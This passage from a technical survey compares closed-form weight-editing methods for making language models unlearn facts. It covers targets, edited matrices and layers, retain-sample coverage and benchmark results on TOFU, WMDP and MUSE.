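They also tried the states for "I don't know." and "Hello." as the neutral target. On the fact set MCF, efficacy (lower is better) was 0.4 for the end-of-text state, 1.0 for the refusal and 0.2 for the greeting. On ZsRE it was 27.9, 27.0 and 27.1. These differences are within the spread between random samples of facts, which fits the earlier evidence that the neutral state has little influence. In two other models, removing the neutral target altogether raised the efficacy score on ZsRE from 32.7 to 36.0 (Llama-3.1-8B) and from 25.4 to 25.6 (Qwen-3-4B), again within the spread. Efficacy only measures whether the model still gives the old answer, not whether it stops, refuses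 or says hello.

A refusal can also be a displacement. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, record the MLP outputs for a set of reference prompts that the model already declines to answer, and take the difference between two averages:

$$d = c\,(\bar m_{\text{ref}} - \bar m_f).$$

Here $\bar m_{\text{ref}}$ is the mean output on the reference prompts and $\bar m_f$ the mean on the forget prompts. The original method has $c = 1$, and *TULIP* (2026) restates it with an adjustable $c$. The reference prompts are either harmful requests, which trigger the model's safety training, or questions about things that do not exist, such as imaginary countries and creatures. (Fact editors can reach a refusal by another route, as Li and colleagues did when they made "I don't know" the new answer.)

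When asked for the date of a forgotten contract, the edited Llama-2-7B gave a fluent answer that named both companies and stated that the date could not be determined. The retrained model made up a date. Shen and colleagues count the made-up date as a fault, and propose judging unlearned models by how clearly they state that they cannot answer. They also describe the goal as imitating a retrained model that states that it cannot answer, but the retrained model in their own example did not do this. Anyone editing the weights therefore has to choose between matching the behavior of a model never trained on the data and producing a polite refusal.

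UUE, the method of Wang and colleagues, aims at the opposite of the old answer. For each forget token, gradient descent finds a vector $\delta$ that, when added to the MLP output $k$, makes the original answer as likely as possible. The strengthened state is $a = k + \delta$, and the edit aims for its antipode, $-a$. The adapter starts as the identity matrix, so the displacement is

$$d = -a - k = -(2k + \delta).$$

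Even with $\delta = 0$, this target would reverse the sign of the MLP's contribution and would need no gradients. Wang and colleagues varied the projector, its threshold, the ridge, the layers and the retain sample, but not $\delta$, so it is unclear how much the extra computation for $\delta$ adds.

A simpler alternative to the antipode is to maximize the distance from $a$. That distance can grow without limit, so the objective has no optimum and therefore no closed-form solution. With the same projector, it left a ROUGE-L of 0.71 on the forget questions of forget01 in Phi-1.5B, compared with 0.32 for the antipode.

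The opposite of a useful state has no particular meaning, so UUE can produce broken answers. When asked where an invented author was born, the edited Phi-1.5B generated "I can't reliably the birthplace." When asked about another author's influence, it generated "With his literature, Nikol Nikolae" and stopped. A few answers were fluent refusals. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several of the answers are incomplete or incoherent, and that the examples illustrate forgetting but not the quality of the responses.

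The targets also differ in how much of the old output they would leave in place if the edit met them exactly:

| Target | Layer's new output on a forget token |
|---|---|
| Suppressed word | $Wk - \beta\alpha_g w_g/\lVert w_g\rVert$ |
| Random direction | $Wk + cu$ |
| End-of-text state | $m_n$ |
| Refusal | $Wk + c(\bar m_{\text{ref}} - \bar m_f)$ |
| Antipode | $-(k+\delta)$ |

Only the end-of-text state makes the new output independent of the old one. The random direction and the refusal move every forget token by the same vector, so the differences between forget tokens stay the same, and anyone who knew the vector could subtract it. Suppression changes the output along a single direction, and the antipode keeps the old output with its sign reversed. This dependence on the old output comes from the chosen targets, not from closed-form editing, since an editor can set $d = t - Wk$ for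 any destination $t$. One could use RMU's destination in GROM's formula as easily as GROM's own shift.

None of these papers compares all five targets using the same solver on the same task, so their scores don't show which target is best.

### How much of the runtime is closed-form

UUE uses a closed-form formula to compute the weight change, but not to find the target. This last step takes only 5.5% of the runtime. Wang and colleagues' variant UUE-L, which replaces the formula with iterative training of two thin matrices, ran slightly faster than the original. The closed form therefore can't be why UUE runs faster than the gradient-based methods.

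Finding the targets also takes more computation as the forget set grows, unlike the eigendecomposition. Each forget token needs its own $\delta$ at each edited layer, and each gradient step runs through the blocks above that layer. MEMIT has the same bottleneck.

Lin and colleagues timed ZeroUnlearn on Llama-3.2-3B. Removing 10 facts took about 0.04 hours and removing 1,000 took between 3.35 and 3.82 hours, depending on the dataset, or 12 to 14 seconds per fact at both sizes. The singular value decomposition behind the projector took less than 0.6 seconds even for 1,000 facts, and they attribute most of the time to extracting keys and outputs and to editing one layer after another. Batorski and colleagues report only 0.4 minutes for ZeroUnlearn on the 400 questions of forget10. They used a smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the two groups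 probably timed different steps.

GROM comes closest to being fully closed-form. Its targets come from word counts and rows of the final matrix, or from a random number generator, and it needs no backpropagation. Batorski and colleagues timed it from the start of key collection until the new weights were written. The table compares GROM with SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimization, on one H100 GPU.

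| Task | Layers GROM edits | GROM, minutes | SimNPO, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU forget05 | 6 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| TOFU forget10 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| WMDP biology | 1 | 0.2 | 21.6 |
| MUSE News | 4 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| MUSE Books | 4 | 0.3 | 53.8 |

The speedup ranges from 1.4 to about 180 times. It is largest on long texts, because GROM samples a fixed number of keys however long the corpus is, while on MUSE the gradient-based methods go through the text ten times. On small question sets the speedup can be slight. On forget10, RMU took 0.6 minutes and gradient difference took 0.8.

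Shen and colleagues derived a closed form for LUNAR too, but they trained the down-projection by gradient descent because they judged that inverting a matrix with one row per key dimension was too slow. GROM's WMDP edit solves a system with 14,336 rows, and the whole procedure took about 12 seconds, which suggests that the closed form is fast enough to use.

There is a better reason not to use LUNAR's formula as it stands. It solves for the whole new matrix. With $G = K_fK_f^\top + K_rK_r^\top$ and a ridge of strength $\lambda$, it can be rearranged as

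$$W_{\text{new}} = W + DK_f^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1} - \lambda W(G+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The middle term is the edit that GROM would make with equal weights on all tokens. The last term shrinks $W$, which has nothing to do with forgetting, and shrinks it most along directions in which the recorded keys are weak. If no key in either set has a component along a direction, $W_{\text{new}}$ maps that direction to zero, which destroys whatever the layer did with other inputs along it. The term appears because the ridge penalizes the size of the new matrix. GROM avoids it by penalizing the size of $\Delta W$ instead.

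### Which matrix to edit

A shift in the output of the down-projection or the attention output matrix reaches the residual stream unaltered. For a matrix further upstream, a small edit changes the stream by approximately

$$J_k\,\Delta W\,k,$$

where $J_k$ contains the derivatives of the stream with respect to the matrix's output for that token.

The factor $J_k$ differs from token to token. In Llama models, for example, token-dependent gate values multiply the up-projection's output before it reaches the down-projection. The same $d$ therefore shifts the stream differently for each forget token, so the editor no longer controls the shift. If a retained output is exactly unchanged, the stream is too, but $J_k$ can amplify a small change, so a bound on the layer's retained error no longer bounds the error in the stream.

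The language-model head, the final matrix, is the only one whose output shift passes through no later blocks before the logits are converted to probabilities. If an edit to the head satisfies $\Delta W K_r = 0$, the next-word probabilities at every sampled position stay exactly the same.

Batorski and colleagues found that editing only the head worked best on ZsRE. In Llama-3.2-3B, efficacy fell from 32.8 to 3.5, while specificity stayed at about 28. Editing the head leaves every hidden state unchanged, provided the head has its own matrix. Some models use the same matrix for the input embeddings and the head, so an engineer has to give the head its own copy first, or the edit will also change the input embeddings of the suppressed words.

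To check their choice of the down-projection, Batorski and colleagues applied the closed-form edit to other matrices in turn, each with the strongest target it allows. The table gives the resulting Final Scores. On MUSE, the score is the average of retained knowledge and a combined measure of forgetting.

| Edited matrix | TOFU forget05 | TOFU forget10 | WMDP | MUSE News | MUSE Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
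| None | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 40.5 | 47.8 |
| Down-projection | 0.790 | 0.747 | 0.63 | 55.5 | 76.2 |
| Attention output | 0.793 | 0.706 | 0.62 | 52.0 | 68.5 |
| Attention values | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 44.3 | 69.5 |
| Up-projection | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 52.2 | 62.9 |
| Attention queries | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 40.9 | 52.4 |

The comparison is cleanest on WMDP, where every matrix has the same kind of target. Editing either of the two matrices that write to the residual stream raised the score from 0.46 to 0.62 or 0.63, while editing any of the other three hardly changed it. Editing the query matrix had little effect on any task. Queries only determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, so no target for them can push the residual stream in a chosen direction.

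For the other tasks, Batorski and colleagues' conclusion that only the matrices that write linearly to the stream achieve the edit is too strong. On forget05, the value matrix matched the down-projection, and the up-projection came close. The value matrix plausibly works because its path to the stream is also linear. Attention averages the values of earlier tokens with weights that do not depend on the values, and the output matrix is linear. Editing the value matrix gives less control, however, because each position receives a blend of shifts from several tokens.

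These scores combine forgetting and utility, so a model that has lost everything still scores about 0.5 on TOFU and WMDP. The value matrix's 0.52 on forget10 could therefore mean partial forgetting or heavy damage. The down-projection is the safest choice in the table, since it was best or within 0.003 of the best on every task. Batorski and colleagues add that it was the only matrix to change privacy leakage on long texts.

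### Which layers to edit

For TOFU and MUSE, GROM picks layers with a *logit lens*, which applies the final matrix to an intermediate output as if no layers followed. Let $m_{\ell,j}$ be the MLP output of layer $\ell$ at token $j$, and $g_j$ the next word. Each layer gets the score

$$S_\ell = \frac{\sum_{j\in\text{forget}}\alpha_{g_j}\,w_{g_j}^\top m_{\ell,j}}{\sum_{j\in\text{forget}}\alpha_{g_j}} \;-\; \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i\in\text{retain}} w_{g_i}^\top m_{\ell,i}.$$

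The first term measures how strongly the layer pushes directly toward the distinctive words of the forget set, and the second measures how strongly it pushes toward the correct words in retained text. GROM edits the run of adjacent layers with the highest average score.

This selected layers 11–15 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama and layers 26–31 or 28–31 in the 7-billion-parameter models. Layers are numbered from zero, so each range ends at the model's last layer. This is expected because the score counts only direct contributions to the logits and ignores anything an early layer writes for later layers to use. On these tasks, simply editing the last few layers would have led to the same selection without computing a score.

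Batorski and colleagues compared the selected layers with alternatives, keeping all other settings fixed. The "early" and "random" alternatives edit the same number of layers as the selected run, and the "wide" alternative extends that run to earlier layers.

| Layers edited | TOFU forget05 | TOFU forget10 | MUSE News | MUSE Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.790 | 0.747 | 55.5 | 76.3 |
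| Early | 0.494 | 0.492 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| Random | 0.492 | 0.705 | 49.1 | 71.6 |
| Last one only | 0.710 | 0.672 | 42.4 | 58.9 |
| Last two only | 0.723 | 0.716 | 44.2 | 64.7 |
| Wide | 0.735 | 0.740 | 45.5 | 72.3 |

Editing early layers destroyed the model's utility. The effect of the number of layers is less clear. Each edited layer adds to the push against the memorized word, so at the same $\beta$, editing eight layers pushes about twice as hard as editing four. The narrow edits may have done worse because they were too weak, and the wide ones because they were too strong. Retuning $\beta$ for each might have narrowed the gaps. The random layers come from a single draw.

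Lin and colleagues used *causal tracing* instead. They garbled the subject of a fact in the prompt so that the model no longer recalled the answer, then restored the original MLP output at one layer and measured how far the answer's probability recovered. At the last token of the subject, the effect peaked in early layers. Editing those layers badly damaged the models' general abilities, so for the Llama models they chose middle layers, where the effect at the last token of the whole prompt was largest. However, ZeroUnlearn takes its keys at the last token of the subject, so the tracing effect that supports this choice was measured at a different token from the one the edit uses.

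To choose which layer to edit in LUNAR, Shen and colleagues tried several and kept the one for which the edited model's responses were most similar to a suitable refusal and least similar to refusals for irrelevant reasons, such as harmfulness. They rejected a criterion that needs less computation, the probability that the response begins with "I", because layers that raised it could make the model repeat "I" continually.

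UUE uses fixed middle layers, in line with earlier findings about where models represent meaning. Wang and colleagues tested this choice on forget01 with Phi-1.5B, which has 24 layers:

| Layers edited | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE-L, forget | ROUGE-L, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (1–6) | 0.029 | 0.458 | 0.392 | 0.672 |
| Middle (10–15) | 0.054 | 0.520 | 0.318 | 0.923 |
| Late (18–23) | 0.006 | 0.517 | 0.655 | 0.920 |

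Both groups found that editing early layers was harmful, and Wang and colleagues suggest that every later block spreads the disturbance. Their results differ for late layers, which worked best for GROM but had too weak an effect for UUE, perhaps because the methods use different targets. GROM pushes against the vector of a particular word, which has the most predictable effect close to the final matrix. UUE's antipode has no such link to the vocabulary and relies on later blocks to turn a strange state into a different answer. UUE's threshold may also contribute, because it used the same absolute cutoff of 0.01 for all layers. If late layers have larger outputs, fewer directions fall below that cutoff and are available to the edit. On WMDP, where GROM uses a random direction instead of word vectors, Batorski and colleagues also moved the edit to an earlier layer (8 of 32), following the convention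 for methods that corrupt hidden states.

### Why each edit needs fresh keys

An edit to one layer changes the keys of every later layer. On forget tokens that is the purpose of the edit, and on retained tokens it happens because preservation is only approximate. Suppose an engineer computes the next layer's edit from the old keys $K$ when the model now produces $K'$. The layer's output then shifts by

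$$\Delta W K' = \Delta W K + \Delta W(K' - K),$$

and the formula controls only the first term.

The two-dimensional example shows both consequences. Its null-space edit, $(0, -1.081)$, moved the output for the forget key $(0.6, 0.8)$ by $-0.865$ and left the output for the retained key $(1, 0)$ unchanged. If an earlier edit has moved the forget key to $(0.6, 0.4)$, the null-space edit shifts its output by only half as much. If an earlier edit has moved the retained key to $(1, 0.05)$, the null-space edit shifts its output by $-0.054$. A small drift in retained keys can do disproportionate harm because the edit is concentrated in directions that the original retained keys barely used, and it is not constrained to preserve the outputs of keys that drift into those directions.

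GROM and ZeroUnlearn collect both sets of keys again at every edited layer, whereas UUE does so only for the forget data. UUE builds the projectors for all layers from the unedited model, so the bound $\sqrt{\gamma}\,\|\Delta W\|$ on the retained shift is guaranteed only at the first edited layer. At later layers, the shift can exceed that bound by as much as $\|\Delta W(K_r' - K_r)\|$. Rebuilding each projector after editing the layers below it would remove this extra term but require more passes over the retain data.

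## What the retain sample covers and where it overlaps the forget set

A closed-form edit constrains one layer's output on a sample of hidden states, but a developer wants a model that can still do everything else. Getting from the constraint to that goal takes an argument of roughly this form:

1. The edit barely changes the layer's output on the sampled keys.
2. Every other key that matters is close to a weighted sum of sampled keys, so its output barely changes either.
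3. Small changes in the layer's output cause only small changes in what the model finally writes.
4. The forget keys differ enough from the retained keys that an edit obeying the constraint can still move them.

Only step 1 follows from the algebra. The other steps depend on the data and the network, and there is evidence against each of them in some settings.

### What happens to a key outside the sample

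Let $x$ be a key that nobody sampled. A projected edit satisfies $\Delta W = \Delta W N$, so

$$\|\Delta W x\| = \|\Delta W N x\| \le \|\Delta W\|\,\|Nx\|.$$

The edit has little effect on the output for a key $x$ if little of $x$ lies in the near-null space, whatever the text is about. If $x$ is a weighted sum of sampled keys, $x = K_r c$, the threshold bound gives $\|\Delta W x\| \le \sqrt{\gamma}\,\|\Delta W\|\,\|c\|$, which weakens as the coefficients in $c$ grow.

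In the two-dimensional example, the sample contains only $(1, 0)$ and the null-space edit is $(0, -1.081)$. If the key $(0.8, 0.6)$ should also be retained but is missing from the sample, the edit shifts its output by $-0.649$, three quarters of the shift in the forget output. Adding this key to the sample would protect it, but the two retained keys would then span the whole plane, so no nonzero edit would preserve both outputs.

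Meng and colleagues sampled Wikipedia text for MEMIT. For UUE, Wang and colleagues combine WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with data close to the forget set, such as questions about TOFU's other invented authors. They propose benign academic texts as the equivalent for WMDP, but name only WikiText when describing that experiment. In it, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU subjects close to the forgotten fields fell from 60.8% to 48.7%, whereas utility on TOFU's smallest task hardly changed. We would expect this difference if WikiText contains little about subjects close to hazardous biology, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

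A general sample can also miss something that many facts share. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Knowledge Editing with Subspace-Aware Key-Value Mappings*, used AlphaEdit to change 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B. The score on neighbouring facts fell from 100 to 31.0. It started at 100 because they tested only prompts that the model had answered correctly before the edits. The average score on six general benchmarks fell only from 63.4 to 62.2, so those benchmarks alone would have made the edits look nearly harmless.

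To trace the damage, Park and colleagues collected the keys of 10,000 subjects and took the leading singular directions as the part that subjects share. On neighbouring prompts, at the first edited layer, the shared part of the key caused a squared shift 81% as large as the whole key did. A projected edit acts only on a key's near-null component, so the shared part must have included directions that AlphaEdit's retained sample barely used. One plausible reason is that these keys come from the last token of a subject's name, and most tokens in ordinary text are not the last token of a name.

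Removing the shared part from each forget key before solving raised the neighbouring score from 31.0 to 74.7. The edited prompts still produced the new answer 96.4% of the time, down from 97.3%, but success on paraphrases fell from 88.7% to 77.9%. So the shared directions had also helped the edit generalize.

### How large the sample has to be

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by reducing the number of WikiText examples in the retain set for Phi-1.5B on forget01. Utility and retained ROUGE-L stayed largely stable under moderate reductions but deteriorated when the sample became much smaller, while forgetting hardly changed. They conclude that UUE's retain sample must be representative but need not be exhaustive.

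However, the deterioration could come from poorer coverage, a looser projector, or both. UUE's threshold is absolute and its Gram matrix sums over tokens, so a smaller sample lowers the eigenvalues and frees more directions for the edit. Having fewer examples from one corpus is also a different problem from using a corpus that lacks the relevant subject.

Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, measured the near-null space directly. They wanted to fine-tune models on new tasks without losing mathematical reasoning, so their retained data are the model's own solutions to mathematics problems. They rank directions by eigenvalue, set aside the leading ones that hold 99% of the keys' squared length, and count the rest as near-null. For Qwen2.5-3B, at six layers spread through the model, they found:

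| Matrix receiving the keys | Key width | Near-null directions, average | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (query, key, value) | 2,048 | 702 (34%) | 393–1,378 |
| MLP up-projection | 2,048 | 597 (29%) | 251–1,138 |
| MLP down-projection | 11,008 | 4,960 (45%) | 1,701–7,343 |

The down-projection, which most closed-form methods edit, has the most room for edits, but the amount varies more than fourfold between layers. The directions that provide this room still contain 1% of the retained keys' squared length, so a typical retained key has about a tenth of its length in them.

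To find out how many examples the estimate needs, Fang and colleagues compared near-null spaces from smaller samples with one from 4,096 examples. If the two spaces have $k_1 \le k_2$ dimensions and principal angles $\theta_i$ between them, the similarity is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k_1k_2}}\sum_{i=1}^{k_1}\cos^2\theta_i.$$

Identical spaces have a similarity of 1, while two random 702-dimensional subspaces of a 2,048-dimensional space would have a similarity of about 0.34. For most layers and matrices, similarity levelled off beyond about 512 examples. Preserving accuracy took fewer examples. Reasoning scores after fine-tuning were stable with 64 to 512 examples, but at 32 the average for Qwen2.5-3B fell from 63.4% to 61.7%. Nearly all of that drop came from one of the eight fine-tuning tasks, after which the model scored 49.2%. Each example is a full worked solution with many tokens, so 64 examples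 contain far more than 64 keys.

Protection also carried over to tests outside the sample. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 67.7% on five reasoning benchmarks before fine-tuning, 67.1% after fine-tuning with a near-null space estimated from one mathematics dataset, and 12.2% after ordinary LoRA. This is the best evidence for step 2 of the argument, but all five benchmarks test mathematics or science. An edit to a general assistant has to preserve its behavior on much more varied text, which probably uses more directions and leaves fewer free. Learning the new tasks also didn't require damaging anything close to mathematics, whereas an unlearning edit deliberately disrupts outputs close to the ones it should preserve.

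### Knowledge holes

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* looks for knowledge holes, which it defines as lost ability on harmless inputs whose hidden states lie close to those of the forget set. The forget set contained 6,128 unsafe questions about images, and the retain set contained school science questions, chosen to be well separated from the harmful content.

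The test applies patterns from the forgotten answers to harmless subjects, such as cooking or gardening. A pattern could be a whole format, such as step-by-step instructions, or a phrase, such as "fill A with B". GPT-4o graded the test answers from 1 to 10.

Unlearning with RMU slightly raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, from 23.8 to 25.3, but answer quality on the harmless neighbours fell from 7.17 to 1.47. A method that trains the model to refuse scored 3.96 on answer quality and refused about a third of the harmless prompts. General benchmarks showed some of the damage, since RMU also lowered the score on VizWiz, a set of photo questions from blind people, from 39.6 to 31.7.

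All the methods in the study use gradient training, so it did not test a closed-form edit. The bound on unsampled keys gives no reason to expect such an edit to be safer if its retain sample is equally remote.

The researchers use a remedy similar to Park and colleagues'. They remove the leading singular directions from the hidden states before applying the forget loss, so that training does not penalize general phrasing, and they also train the model on forget text with the content words masked. In LLaVA, this restored answer quality to 7.07 while unsafe answers stayed at 0%. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, however, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 17% in the original model to 80%. The researchers suggest that this model refuses so often that the filter treated refusals as general phrasing. Which directions are "general" appears to depend on the model, and a method that misidentifies them can protect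 the behaviour it should remove.

### Whether small errors stay small

If the retained outputs at the edited layer shift by a small vector $e$, the final hidden state shifts by roughly $Je$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of all the later blocks combined. None of the closed forms limits the size of $J$. If the model always picks the most likely next token, and that token's logit exceeds the runner-up's by $m$, the choice stays the same as long as every logit changes by less than $m/2$. But once one token changes, the model continues from different text.

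Fang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the editable space can overlap the retained keys by a fairly large amount before performance drops sharply. They lowered the 99% cutoff in steps, which let the update change more heavily used directions. At 80%, a fifth of the retained keys' squared length lay in the editable space, yet Qwen2.5-1.5B still averaged 77.5% on the mathematics test GSM8K after fine-tuning, compared with 80.1% before. At 75%, the average dropped to 58.8%, but the model scored 78.5% after fine-tuning on one set of science questions and 28.9% after fine-tuning on questions about social situations. Both runs used the same retained keys and cutoff, so a bound based only on those could not have predicted the difference.

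The average error can also be small even when the error at important tokens is large. Park and colleagues measured the change in the residual stream at every token of a news paragraph after edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and their own method. The change was generally most noticeable at the last token of a name, such as "ner" in "Donner". Earlier research found that models gather much of their information about an entity at this position. A retain term that averages over all tokens gives these few positions little weight.

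UUE also damaged retained answers far more when applied to early layers than to middle ones. Changes to early outputs pass through more blocks, and those outputs may also be smaller, which would make the same absolute shift a larger relative disturbance from the start.

### When forget keys resemble retained keys

Better coverage leaves fewer directions for the edit, because the edit cannot use any direction that the sample protects. If a forget key $k$ is orthogonal to the near-null space, then $Nk = 0$ and no projected edit can change its output, whatever the edit's target or strength. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

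Partial overlap is more common. Take one retained key and one forget key, both of length 1, and let $s$ be the sine of the angle between them. The projector removes the part of $k$ along the retained key and leaves a vector $Nk$ of length $s$. For a single forget key, the closed form becomes

$$\Delta W = \frac{d\,(Nk)^\top}{s^2+\mu}, \qquad \Delta W k = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\mu}\,d,$$

because $(Nk)^\top k = s^2$. The fraction $s^2/(s^2+\mu)$ is the share of the target that the edit achieves, and the size of the edit is $s/(s^2+\mu)$ times the length of the target. With $\mu = 0.1$, as in the two-dimensional example:

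| $s$ | Cosine similarity of the keys | Share of target achieved | Size of edit, relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 86% | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 71% | 1.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 47% | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 9% | 0.91 |

As the keys become more similar, the edit first grows to compensate and then shrinks, because the ridge penalty outweighs the benefit of further growth. The edit can therefore disturb unsampled keys most at intermediate similarity, where it is largest. At $s = 0.3$, it is almost 50% larger than at $s = 0.8$ but achieves about half as much forgetting.

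A weaker ridge restores the forgetting but disturbs those unsampled keys more. With $\mu = 0.001$ and $s = 0.1$, the edit achieves 91% of the target change but is itself nine times as large as that change. Many similar forget tokens have the same effect as a weaker ridge, since $n$ copies of one key change the share to $ns^2/(ns^2+\mu)$, which is equivalent to dividing $\mu$ by $n$.

The bottom row of the table, $s = 0.1$, describes a realistic case. Under the 99% rule, retained keys have on average 1% of their squared length in the near-null space, and forget keys from the same kind of text would have about the same proportion there. TOFU comes close to this case because it describes its forgotten and retained authors in the same style. Before solving for an edit, an editor can check this proportion by computing $\|Nk\|^2/\|k\|^2$ for the forget keys at each candidate layer.

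### Pretrained facts and fine-tuned contracts

Coverage and overlap may both have affected the results of a comparison by Li and colleagues. They tested five fact editors as unlearning methods on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, with fewer runs on Llama-3.1-8B. One dataset has 217 questions about real authors and world facts, which the models had learned in pretraining. The other, PISTOL, has 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts. For PISTOL, they first fine-tuned the models on all the contracts until the answers were perfect, then tried to make them unlearn some of the contracts.

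The table shows results for Llama-2-7B when the forget set is 40 facts or 20 contract questions. The editing methods use refusals as the new answers. The score is ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer. Before unlearning, it was 0.82 for the facts and 1.00 for the contracts.

| Method | Facts, forget | Facts, retain | Contracts, forget | Contracts, retain |
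|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WISE (edits in a side memory) | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Preference training for refusals | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |

On Llama-2, AlphaEdit gave the best balance on pretrained facts but erased most of the model's knowledge of the retained contracts. Mistral similarly scored 0.66 on retained facts and 0.12 on retained contracts. Li and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B only on the facts. After AlphaEdit, it scored 0.85 on retained questions but still scored 0.52 on forgotten ones, so the method's success on Llama-2 did not fully carry over.

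Li and colleagues suggest that models store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently, and that editors suit pretrained knowledge because they were designed for it. The projector could also explain the difference. AlphaEdit normally computes it from general text such as Wikipedia, which contains many facts about real authors but nothing like the invented contracts. The contracts also share a template, so their keys are probably similar, and an edit to the forgotten contracts would also affect similar ones that the projector doesn't protect. To save computation, Li and colleagues also reduced the sample used to compute the projector to 1,000, compared with 100,000 in MEMIT.

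This explanation is an inference, and the paper's results support it only in part. When the number of forgotten contract questions rose to 40, AlphaEdit in Llama-2-7B scored 0.01 on the retained contracts but 0.73 on world facts, as we would expect from a projector computed on general text. But preference training, which uses no projector, got the same two scores. In Mistral, AlphaEdit scored 0.02 on both, so the projector failed to protect even the general facts there. A direct test would add retained contracts to the sample and recompute the projector. If the keys are as similar as the template suggests, this would protect the retained contracts by making the forgotten ones harder to change.

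The wording of the refusal also made a difference. The basic version picks a random sentence from a list of ways to say "I don't know". In a second version, the model sees three examples and then writes a refusal that mentions the subject of the question. With 20 forgotten facts, the second version lowered AlphaEdit's score on rephrased forget questions, where lower is better, from 0.21 to 0.10, but it also lowered the score on retained answers from 0.74 to 0.70. For WISE, it improved the rephrased score from 0.56 to 0.48 but worsened the score on the original forget questions from 0.26 to 0.46. Twenty human raters judged that the tailored refusals fitted the questions better.

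For MEMIT, which worked only after Li and colleagues joined several questions into one prompt, they tried several group sizes on 80 forgotten facts:

| Questions per prompt | Number of edits | MEMIT, forget | MEMIT, retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

Joining too few questions left the model broken, but joining too many prevented the edit from removing the facts. The best settings came close to AlphaEdit, which scored 0.11 and 0.75 on the same 80 facts without joining questions.

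### Adjacent and remote retained data

An average over retained data can hide all of this, because close neighbours of the forget set are usually a small part of that data. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the retain set into an adjacent part, closely related to the forget set, and a remote part. In one experiment, an image classifier sorts the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad groups. It has to stop recognizing aquarium fish as fish while still recognizing the four other kinds of fish. The table gives accuracy on training images, in percent.

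| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish (adjacent) | Other 95 classes (remote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 76.7 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| GDR (corrects conflicting gradients) | 4.9 | 31.9 | 96.1 |
| DELETE (distillation) | 0.0 | 3.6 | 98.4 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 0.0 | 98.2 | 98.4 |

DELETE had all but erased the category of fish, yet its average over the 99 retained classes would be about 94.5%.

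The method of Cheng and colleagues first raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on remote data constant, and allows performance on adjacent data to get worse. It then restores performance on the adjacent data with gradient steps, from which it removes any component that would change the forget loss or the remote loss. On its own, this second stage made the model recognize some forgotten images again. The average loss on the forgotten images stayed constant, but the loss fell for images resembling the other fish and rose for the rest, so accuracy on aquarium fish rose to 18.9%. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by also penalizing changes in the distribution of losses. Similarly, a closed-form retain penalty that controls only an average can miss damage to some of the retained examples.

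Their success is consistent with the overlap formula because gradient training can change earlier layers until the two kinds of fish produce different keys, whereas an edit to one matrix leaves that matrix's keys unchanged. Greater similarity still made the task harder. When they made a vision transformer forget a subgroup of women's faces defined by age and glasses, test accuracy on the adjacent faces fell from 89.9% to 75.1%, and the model still classified 25.5% of the forgotten test faces correctly.

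Cheng and colleagues aim for the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set rather than a match with a retrained model. A classifier retrained without aquarium fish would probably still label many of them as fish, because it would have learned from the other four kinds of fish. If the goal were to match that classifier, some of the knowledge that overlap prevents an edit from removing would not need to be removed.

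## Measured forgetting against preserved capability

GROM, UUE and ZeroUnlearn have the fullest benchmark results of the closed-form unlearning methods for language models. In its own paper, each balances forgetting and retention better than the methods it was compared with. However, the three papers mostly use different models, forget sets and measures. When two papers cover the same task, their figures for the same competing method can differ widely.

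### Invented authors

Batorski and colleagues tested GROM on two TOFU tasks, forget05 with Llama-2-7B-Chat and forget10 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They compared it with gradient-based methods and four fact editors. All four editors used the same retain statistics and procedure for finding targets, so they differ only in the update rule. The forgetting score below is one minus the average of ROUGE-L, answer probability and extraction strength on the forget questions.

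| Method | Forgetting, forget05 | Utility, forget05 | Forgetting, forget10 | Utility, forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Reference (retained authors only) | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Gradient difference | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Preference training for refusals | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| ROME | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
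| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
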